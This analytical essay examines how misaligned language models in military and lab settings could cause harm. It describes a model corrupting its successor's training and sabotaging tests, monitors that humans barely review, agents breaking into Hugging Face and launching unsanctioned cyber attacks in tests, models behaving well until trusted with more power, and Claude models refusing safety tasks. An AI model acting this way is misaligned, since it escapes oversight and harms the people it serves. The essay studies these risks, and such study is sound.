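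The Pentagon's public remarks have focused on a different danger. Emil Michael said at a Washington Post event on 4 June 2026 that companies must be "careful and thoughtful" about the "weaponization potential" of their models. C4ISRNet's *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* reports that he was referring to "cyber weapons" such as Anthropic's Mythos. He wanted companies to let the government examine such models for 30 days, which could help officials find weaknesses in electricity grids and hospitals. He said OpenAI, Google and "even Anthropic" had agreed.

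Michael was talking about what a released model could do to other people's computers, not about theft of weights or tampering with the models his own department uses. Two days earlier, an executive order had set up a voluntary scheme for the Defense Department to scan companies' systems for software vulnerabilities before release. Such scans can find flaws in ordinary code but would not reveal a bias in the weights. The government may be doing more in private. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures.

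In March, Michael warned that Anthropic might deliberately deliver a corrupted model. An intruder in Anthropic's training systems could do the same damage without the company's knowledge. Excluding Anthropic moves that risk to the training systems of OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which spies also have strong reasons to attack.

### A model that helps to build its successor

A copy of a model on a closed military network has almost no way to influence the next version, because the developer trains that version elsewhere. Its only route is the feedback that the Pentagon sends back. Copies that work inside the developer could have more influence, because they write code, prepare training data and help to test new models.

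These copies already do a large share of the work, according to company figures that Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) collect in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from Apollo Research:

- Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, as of November 2026.
- Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The higher figure is for August, when about 30,000 agents were working at the company at any one time.
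- OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour in November.

The companies report all these figures themselves and choose what to measure. In its September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic says it used its models to rate who led the work. The figures also measure quantity more than influence. A model might write 90 per cent of the code while people make every important choice, or write 10 per cent of it and decide what goes into the training data.

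Pistillo and colleagues warn of a "misalignment cycle", in which a misaligned model corrupts the training of its successor and sabotages the tests that would reveal the problem. The successor, also misaligned but more capable, can then do the same with less risk of discovery. To do this, a model needs an aim that it would pass on, access to training or testing, the skill to make a change that works as intended, and a way to get past reviewers. The skill required is easy to underestimate, since human researchers with full access often fail to predict what a change in training will do.

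Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million records. People read only about 50 of them, which is one flag in 2,000 and at most one record in a million. Most of the unread records are surely harmless, and a good monitor would pass the worst cases to the human readers. But AI systems filter and summarise the flags before people see them, and if the monitor ran on the same model as the agents, it might share the fault it was supposed to catch.

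People still make the decisions that matter most. The executive summary of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* treats the rise to 26 per cent as a sign that companies are increasingly handing over safety and deployment decisions. The body of the report qualifies this, saying that people still set the overall direction of research and decide whether to train or release a model. They could stop a bad successor if the tests they rely on are sound. The report also quotes a company's warning that teams may "accept code changes they don't fully understand", so their approval may sometimes be a weaker check than it seems.

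A study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides some direct evidence against sabotage. According to a summary by Nexairi, a technology site, AISI used four frontier models as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. Two Claude models frequently refused safety-related tasks, but they gave their reasons openly. AISI acknowledged that the study had serious limitations, and results from four models do not establish how later ones would behave.

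A model could also influence the software around its replacement, because code it wrote can stay in use after the model is retired. For example, a coding model at an integrator might write part of the data connection that decides which reports the next summariser receives. The main barrier is the engineer who approves the code, but she could mistake a small bias in the selection of reports for an accidental error.

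### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main purpose was to find out how the test's scoring worked. Transformer reports that OpenAI missed many warning signs because it had not set up proper monitoring.

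AISI also had an incident that month, when some agents it was testing in simulated networks acted against real people and organisations. The tests covered seven models over 122 runs. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI knew of no real-world harm. OpenAI counts two actions by its model and says nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use their internet access. The software developer Simon Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising", since AISI had given the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' hacking safeguards.

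In September AISI published an entirely simulated test in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks reach a target through software it relies on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports them in 29.2 per cent of runs for Astra and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

That result seems to contradict OpenAI's claims that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results could be true, because ordinary coding offers fewer incentives to misbehave than a hacking exercise, and a more capable model may complete attacks that a weaker one would attempt but fail to complete. OpenAI also concedes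 that the models' ability to recognise tests limits its findings.

AISI tested Astra with OpenAI's hacking filters turned off, so the result is less relevant to ordinary customers. It may be more relevant to the military, whose versions of commercial models can have weaker safeguards. For example, the scoring software in Claude Gov could not block anything.

No public report places any of these incidents on a classified military network, and none of the incidents shows a plan to take power. According to IT Brief UK, AISI attributes the agent's behavior to its persistent pursuit of its assigned objective. That supports one part of the takeover argument, that a capable agent may cross boundaries when doing so helps with its task. The argument also depends on the agent having an aim that lasts across tasks, and these incidents provide no evidence of one.

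### Acting together across many deployments

A summary that omits a crucial report could lead to one bad strike. Taking control of a country, or keeping its armed forces from responding while someone else takes control, would require many deployments to go wrong at about the same time and in complementary ways. An insider or intruder could try to arrange this in advance through training, while a misaligned model would have to do it without an outside planner.

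Agents can coordinate by communicating, as they did in the Hugging Face incident, where they had similar tasks and a shared message board. But a summariser at one headquarters normally has no way to message a planning tool at another. Agents also don't always cooperate when they can communicate. About 500 of the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident did not join the attack, and Transformer reports that Anthropic's researchers saw groups of agents get into "turf wars" when their goals clashed.

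Copies of one model could also act alike without any contact, because they share the same weights. Suppose a model had learned to play down warnings whenever the reports described a certain kind of crisis. The reports themselves would be the signal, and every office that used the model would get falsely reassuring summaries on the same day. With models from different developers, this would need the same fault to arise several times. If each of three developers had an independent 1 per cent chance of producing it, the chance that all three models had the fault would be

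0.01³ = 0.000001, or one in a million.

If all the offices used one developer's model, the chance would be one in a hundred. These figures are only illustrative, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. Banerjee argues that models from different companies are unlikely to share a secret loyalty, because one attacker would have to get into every company. They could well share misalignment, since every developer faces the same unsolved problem and a method that fails at one may fail at the others. Using several suppliers therefore protects the Pentagon better against an insider than against misalignment.

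It is also much easier for copies of a model to act alike than to coordinate. A takeover might need one deployment to delay fuel while another hid troop movements and a third reassured a commander. Each copy would receive only its own prompts, and some offices might be running an older version. A copy would therefore have to infer what the others were doing from what it would do in their place. Shared weights would make this easier, but no public experiment has shown current models dividing a plan this way across isolated networks.

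Shared weights help the defenders too, because a fault found in one office is probably present in all of them. Suppose 100 offices use the same model, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of noticing a fault before it does serious harm. The chance that at least one of them notices is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87 per cent.

This works for a fault that shows up in daily use, but it does little against one that appears only in a crisis, because none of the 100 offices could notice it beforehand. It also requires an analyst who finds a strange omission to report it to someone who can warn the other 99 offices. In a static deployment, the Pentagon would have to collect and compare those reports itself, across networks that are separate for good reasons.

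## Compare this access with formally granted command

A misaligned model could do harm through its ordinary work, such as writing summaries and code, or through permission to use force. Only people hold command authority, so the closest a machine comes to formally granted command is a standing permission to fire, which a commander gives in advance. Air-defence weapons have had such permissions for decades, so the comparison can be based partly on the record of one of them, the US Army's Patriot.

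### Three cases on six points

Suppose a language model summarises intelligence for every headquarters in a theatre, the region where one command runs operations, and its summaries understate warnings about one enemy. In a second case, a coding model writes a drone navigation function with a fault that appears only near the edge of a map grid. An engineer approves the function, and the whole fleet receives it. In a third, an air-defence battery has orders to fire automatically at incoming missiles, and its software mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile.

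The cases differ in how far one fault spreads, whether a person can still stop it, how fast it does harm, how long it lasts, and how easily people can detect and reverse it.

| | Slanted summaries | Flawed drone code | Battery with permission to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Every office that uses the model | Every drone that receives the update | The airspace within the battery's range |
| Last human check | The officer decides, but without the missing warning | The engineer approves the code, and nobody checks it in flight | The crew can stop a shot if it acts in time |
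| Speed | Hours or days | No effect for months, then seconds | Seconds |
| Persistence | Until someone replaces the model or corrects its instructions | Until someone rewrites the function, even if the model has gone | Until a commander withdraws the permission |
| Detection | Hard, because the summary shows no sign of what it omits | Hard before a failure, easier afterwards | Fairly easy once an aircraft is missing |
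| Reversal | Quick to order but slow to complete | A software update, if the drones can receive it | One order |

The battery's small breadth is a little misleading, because batteries of the same type run the same software and share its faults. However, each one can shoot only at what comes within range.

The cases also differ in what happens if people do nothing. A strike recommended by a model doesn't take place if the officer ignores the recommendation, whereas a battery in automatic mode fires its missile unless the crew intervenes. An omission from a model's summary is more like the battery, because it can lead to harm without the officer accepting any bad advice. If the summary leaves out a warning that the enemy is about to attack a base, the base may be hit because she carries on as before.

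Computer scientists worried about flawed code long before language models existed. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), an article on military automation, describes the objections of David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on the Reagan administration's missile-defence programme. Parnas warned that programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy weapons, and that the software would probably contain "subtle but fatal errors" if the enemy could change those weapons on the day of battle. He noted that military software becomes reliable through repairs in the field. For example, programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter, and people found debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam.

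A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time to repair a fault. In a long war, there would normally be time to repair a drone fleet, and engineers can read the faulty function once they know where to look. The drone code is therefore most dangerous if the fault appears across the whole fleet on the first day of the war.

### Patriot in 2003

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot cannot fire until an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot units engaged 11 targets. Nine were Iraqi missiles. The other two were a British Tornado, which the system had classified as a missile that homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18, which it had classified as a ballistic missile. Three aircrew died. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a report by an Army psychologist who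 investigated the incidents, gives these figures.

The second shot happened despite a safeguard commanders had added after the first. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then radio interference created a false missile track on the radar. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), the officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. He didn't know, or had forgotten, that the batteries below him were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and locked on to the F/A-18. The standby setting worked as designed, but it depended on an officer understanding what would happen when he removed it.

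The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, responded by forbidding them to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again in that war. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that it had hit an F/A-18, but a missing jet is soon investigated, and the Air Force could withdraw permission to fire with a single change to the rules of engagement. Because a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to seek approval, the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

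Withdrawing a language model can take much longer than withdrawing a permission if the military wants to replace the model. Judge Lin wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", but the Pentagon had still not finished removing Claude after six months. The Air Force could withdraw a permission overnight because it was willing to go without the capability, whereas the Pentagon wanted to keep the capability and change the supplier.

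### An illustrative count

Suppose the summariser produces 10,000 assessments a month and slants 1 per cent of them, and reviewers miss 20 per cent of the slanted ones. The number of decisions affected is

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.20 = 20.

If an air-defence battery fires five times that month without review, it makes five decisions. By this count the summariser, which has no authority, has four times as much influence.

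The comparison is unfair to the battery, because most of its shots are probably correct. At the rate of 2003, when two engagements out of 11 were mistakes, five shots would include

5 × 2 ÷ 11 ≈ 0.9 wrongful ones.

The count of 20 may also be too high, since an officer can read a slanted assessment and still make the same decision. If only one in ten of these assessments changes a decision, the summariser causes two wrong decisions a month. The battery then does more harm if the average wrongful shot is more than about 2.2 times as bad as the average wrong decision. If all 20 assessments change a decision, that threshold rises to about 22 times. Shooting down a friendly jet could easily be 22 times as bad as sending a patrol down the wrong road, but it is not 22 times as bad as leaving a crowded base undefended.

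All these inputs are uncertain. Eleven engagements are too few for a reliable error rate, and the Army has changed its training and procedures since 2003. The rate also depends heavily on the denominator. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights during the war and about 60 Patriot fire units, which together could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The same two mistakes amount to 18 per cent of engagements but only one for every 20,500 flights, so software can identify friendly aircraft correctly almost every time and still cause several deaths in a month.

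The 20 per cent miss rate is probably too low for omissions. An officer with time for only four of her forty reports would miss 90 per cent of omissions. If reviewers miss them at that rate, the number of affected decisions rises from 20 to 90.

The timing and direction of errors can matter more than any of these numbers. Twenty slanted assessments spread over a quiet month might do little damage, while three on the night before an invasion could leave an army unprepared. If the errors are random, some exaggerate the threat and others understate it, and a commander who compares several assessments will notice the disagreement. But if all the assessments understate the threat, as those from copies of one model might, comparing them would reassure her.

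A single mistaken shot can also outweigh everything else, since destroying a neutral nuclear power's jet during a crisis could start a war. The count is useful mainly for identifying the facts a comparison would need: how often reviewers catch a slanted assessment, how often such an assessment changes a decision, and whether the errors all lean the same way.

### The argument that access matters more

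*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power or even trying to. It describes politicians who still make the decisions but rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. The military equivalent is a commander who signs every order, while models supply her picture of the enemy, her list of options and a summary of the legal advice. Her formal authority is unchanged, so records of who holds command would not show the models' influence.

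Access also influences decisions earlier than command does. By the time an officer approves a strike, summaries have already influenced where the drones looked and which sites she saw. Access is also far more widespread. The coalition had at most 62 Patriot fire units in Iraq in 2003, whereas GenAI.mil had more than two million users in one week of September 2026. Most of those users were doing harmless work, so the comparison exaggerates the danger, but one model version could affect all of them. Summarisers also do not go through the senior reviews that autonomous weapons do.

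AI tools that only advise have already changed the scale of a war, even though people kept the authority to approve each attack. *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that AI tools allowed Israel to go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day, about 730 times as many. Israeli commanders chose to use the tools this way, so the increase is not an example of a misaligned model.

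Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, also explains why a slanted summary might go undetected for a long time. Judges notice when a chatbot invents a legal citation, but in war the truth about a target is often unavailable even afterwards, the records are secret, and courts tend to defer to the military. Military researchers attributed about half of the incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification. If people already make that many mistakes, a model's errors would be hard to tell apart from theirs.

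Part of *Gradual Disempowerment* supports the opposite conclusion, however. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments depend on soldiers and police who can refuse orders, which limits what a government can do to its own people. Machines that replaced the soldiers would remove that limit, but a summariser leaves the soldiers in place and still able to refuse. This argument is therefore a reason to worry about armed machines that act on orders, and about who can give those orders. The paper is also about whole societies over a long period, and it contains no evidence from a military deployment.

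### The argument for formal command

Firing a weapon takes more than a decision to use it. Before an aircraft takes off, ground crews pull the safety pins from its bombs, and the pilot has to arm and release them in flight. A nuclear launch order must carry codes that the crew can authenticate, and at least two people have to act together. A model that only writes text can't do any of this itself, so it would have to mislead a series of people, any of whom might refuse, ask a question or notice that the order had not come through the usual channel. With a battery in automatic mode, people have already removed most of these barriers by loading it, connecting it to a radar and authorising it to fire.

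On this view, the most important decision is which permissions to give a machine, and the best-known general argument for it comes from outside military studies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, define power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that this matters more than intelligence. They are more hopeful about preventing capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power than about making powerful systems want the right things. They recommend methods that engineers already use:

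- least privilege, which gives a system access only to what its task requires;
- circuit breakers, which stop it automatically when it crosses a set limit;
- fail-safes, which put it into a safe state when it malfunctions;
- designs that let people undo its actions.

They have less confidence in requiring a person to approve every action, because that person either slows the system so much that a less safe one replaces it, or starts approving actions without properly reviewing them.

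Each of these methods has a military use. For example, a summariser with least privilege could read reports but not send orders. But Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because much of it is classified and its dynamics are unusual. Sullivan takes up this exception, arguing that the forces that slow AI adoption elsewhere, such as lawsuits, regulators and the fear of losing money, are weak in armed forces or even speed adoption up. Taxpayers pay for the failures, and civilians on the battlefield suffer the worst effects of errors. So the engineering advice still applies to the Pentagon, but the expectation that institutions will adopt AI slowly and carefully probably doesn't.

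*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* gives a different reason to think people will keep command, which is that machines will be bad at it. Commercial AI does well where there is plenty of data, many chances to practise and a stable set of rules. Wars are rare and confusing, and the enemy tries to deceive. The article dates from November 2023, before the recent frontier models and the Pentagon's agreements with their developers, so its doubts about what AI can do need updating. Its prediction that armed forces will use AI mainly in orderly, bureaucratic settings, and will build more bureaucracy so that AI can work, has held up better. A headquarters full of reports is such a setting, so AI's access there is a concern even if the article is right that machines would command badly.

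The other argument for the priority of command is that people often ignore advice. Automation bias was far from universal among the West Point cadets. A misaligned model that had to persuade people would fail much more often than one whose output took effect by default.

Patriot's history weakens this argument. For about 20 years, automated air defences operated under a requirement for "positive human control", which, according to Hawley, nobody clearly defined. In practice, officials were satisfied if there was a "warm body" at the console. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in effect, a fully automated one. If he is right, the difference between advice and permission depends on the crew's training and the time it has, as well as on who holds the authority. A system whose target recommendations a commander has 36 seconds to approve comes quite close to exercising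 command, much closer than a summariser used by an officer with three hours to check the sources.

### How a good record can lead to command

Some writers think access matters mainly because it leads to command. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes a loss of control through a series of small, sensible decisions, each of which saves time or money. Once AI systems set the pace of operations, an armed force needs more AI to keep up and cannot remove the systems without endangering itself. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the idea of gradual disempowerment to weapons. It argues that military leaders will "inevitably" conclude that AI should replace human operators. As a remedy, it suggests that each country insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons.

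Patriot is the best-documented example of this process. When the Army introduced it in 1984, the official guidance was not to use automatic mode, because the software handled ambiguous situations badly. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to manage each engagement, so crews switched to automatic. This seemed to work, and the Army came away very confident, with an attitude that Hawley summarises as "trusting the system without question". It shortened operators' training and put less experienced people in the crews, although a series of tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft. Hawley had predicted trouble in an unpublished 1992 paper. He writes that the Army moved towards the situation of 2003 "by degrees", and nobody seems to have made a single decision to trust the machine that much.

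Patriot earned this trust with a short record, and its success against ballistic missiles was little evidence of how the software would perform with thousands of friendly aircraft in the sky. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but that in 2003 there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The board recommended giving operators more control.

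The same history shows that the process can be reversed, so "inevitably" is too strong. The Air Force took back the permission to fire within weeks of granting it, and was still withholding it when Hawley wrote in 2017. But it acted only after three people had died in circumstances that clearly involved the machine. If a summariser's errors are harder to see, officials may have no such occasion to reconsider.

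A language model could follow a similar path. A command might use it first to summarise reports, then to rank targets. A year later, someone might notice that officers had approved 99 per cent of its recommendations and ask why they still needed to approve each one. Directive 3000.09 would normally require senior review before a weapon could act on the model's choices without an operator, but the reviewers would have an impressive record to consider. There is also pressure from above to use AI. Sullivan notes that Hegseth, in his AI strategy of January 2026, threatens to review the funding of exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate AI and autonomous capabilities".

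A good record is decent evidence that an ordinary model will perform well in a new job, provided the new job resembles the old one. It may be very weak evidence for a misaligned model with hidden behaviour, since a model that behaved well only until it had more power would earn the same record as a trustworthy one. No public source shows that a frontier model has moved from giving advice to having permission to fire. Patriot, which did get that permission, was a weapon designed to fire automatically, whereas a model used for summarising could fire only if engineers connected it to a weapon and officials approved the connection.

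### Decision sovereignty

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, look at the whole process around a decision instead of only the person who makes it. They define decision sovereignty as the ability of a state or its armed forces to keep authoritative control over six parts of that process:

- policy: which kinds of output may inform which kinds of action;
- routing: which model, backup or human reviewer handles a task;
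- version: when to install, keep, replace or restore a model;
- constraint: what the system refuses, and when it must pass a case to someone more senior;
- audit: the logs and records that let people reconstruct what happened;
- action: final approval, above all where force is involved.

An armed force can keep a person in the loop and still lack decision sovereignty if a supplier determines which options that person sees. A force that uses a supplier's model heavily can keep its sovereignty if it controls these six things.

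Wei and Shu identify five ways in which a supplier can influence military decisions without having authority over them. None requires bad intentions. The supplier can build restrictions into the model or the contract (policy injection). It can change the model's behaviour through updates (version drift). It gains bargaining power because it could stop the service (withdrawal leverage). It may have information about the model that the customer needs to work out why an answer was missing or altered (audit asymmetry). Staff may also gradually adjust their expectations to what the model readily does (normative drift). For example, an analyst whose model refuses to translate messages about killings may stop submitting them, and after a year her office may have forgotten that it used to cover them.

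The six controls can serve as a rough scorecard, although Wei and Shu propose no scale. The Pentagon gets two points for each control it clearly held, one for each it shared and none for each the vendor held. The scores cover Claude Gov inside Palantir's software in January 2026. The facts about Anthropic's access come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

| Control | Situation in January 2026 | Points |
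|---|---|---|
| Policy | The Pentagon decided how to use the output, but its contract terms barred two uses | 1 |
| Routing | Palantir built the connections to the model, while the command assigned the human reviewers | 1 |
| Version | Anthropic could not change the installed model, and the Pentagon decided when to replace it | 2 |
| Constraint | Anthropic had trained the refusals into the weights, and only a new version could remove them | 0 |
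| Audit | Anthropic could not see the prompts or risk scores, but nobody could fully explain the model's answers | 1 |
| Action | Military personnel approved every operation | 2 |

The total is 7 out of 12, but several of the scores are debatable. A stricter judge would take a point off for version control, because the Pentagon had the right to replace Claude but needed months to do it. The routing score is partly a guess, since the public record does not show how much of Palantir's configuration the government could change by itself. The total also weights all six controls equally, although they are not equally important, and few people would give up final approval of a strike to get better logs.

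Still, the scorecard shows where the dispute came from. The Pentagon had strong control over version and action, the controls most relevant to its claim that Anthropic might interfere during an operation. It was weakest on constraint, which the D.C. Circuit relied on when it upheld the designation. As a simpler test, Wei and Shu suggest asking whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or lost its certification. Claude's removal suggests that it could, as long as the old copy kept running for several months.

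Wei and Shu describe their paper as conceptual. It reports no experiment and leaves measuring decision sovereignty to future research. It also promotes their own design, the "Energetic Paradigm", but they keep its internal methods as trade secrets, so outsiders cannot check whether it works.

More importantly for a comparison with command, the paper is about suppliers, not misaligned models. A government could download open weights, run them on its own servers, write its own filters and score close to 12, while the weights contained a behaviour that neither the government nor the developer knew about. Wei and Shu recommend a design in which models produce only advice, a separate layer controlled by the state checks it, and a person has to turn it into an order. That should stop a misaligned model from firing a weapon directly. But the design's main barrier is between advice and action, and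 a summary that leaves out a warning has already caused harm by the time it reaches that barrier.
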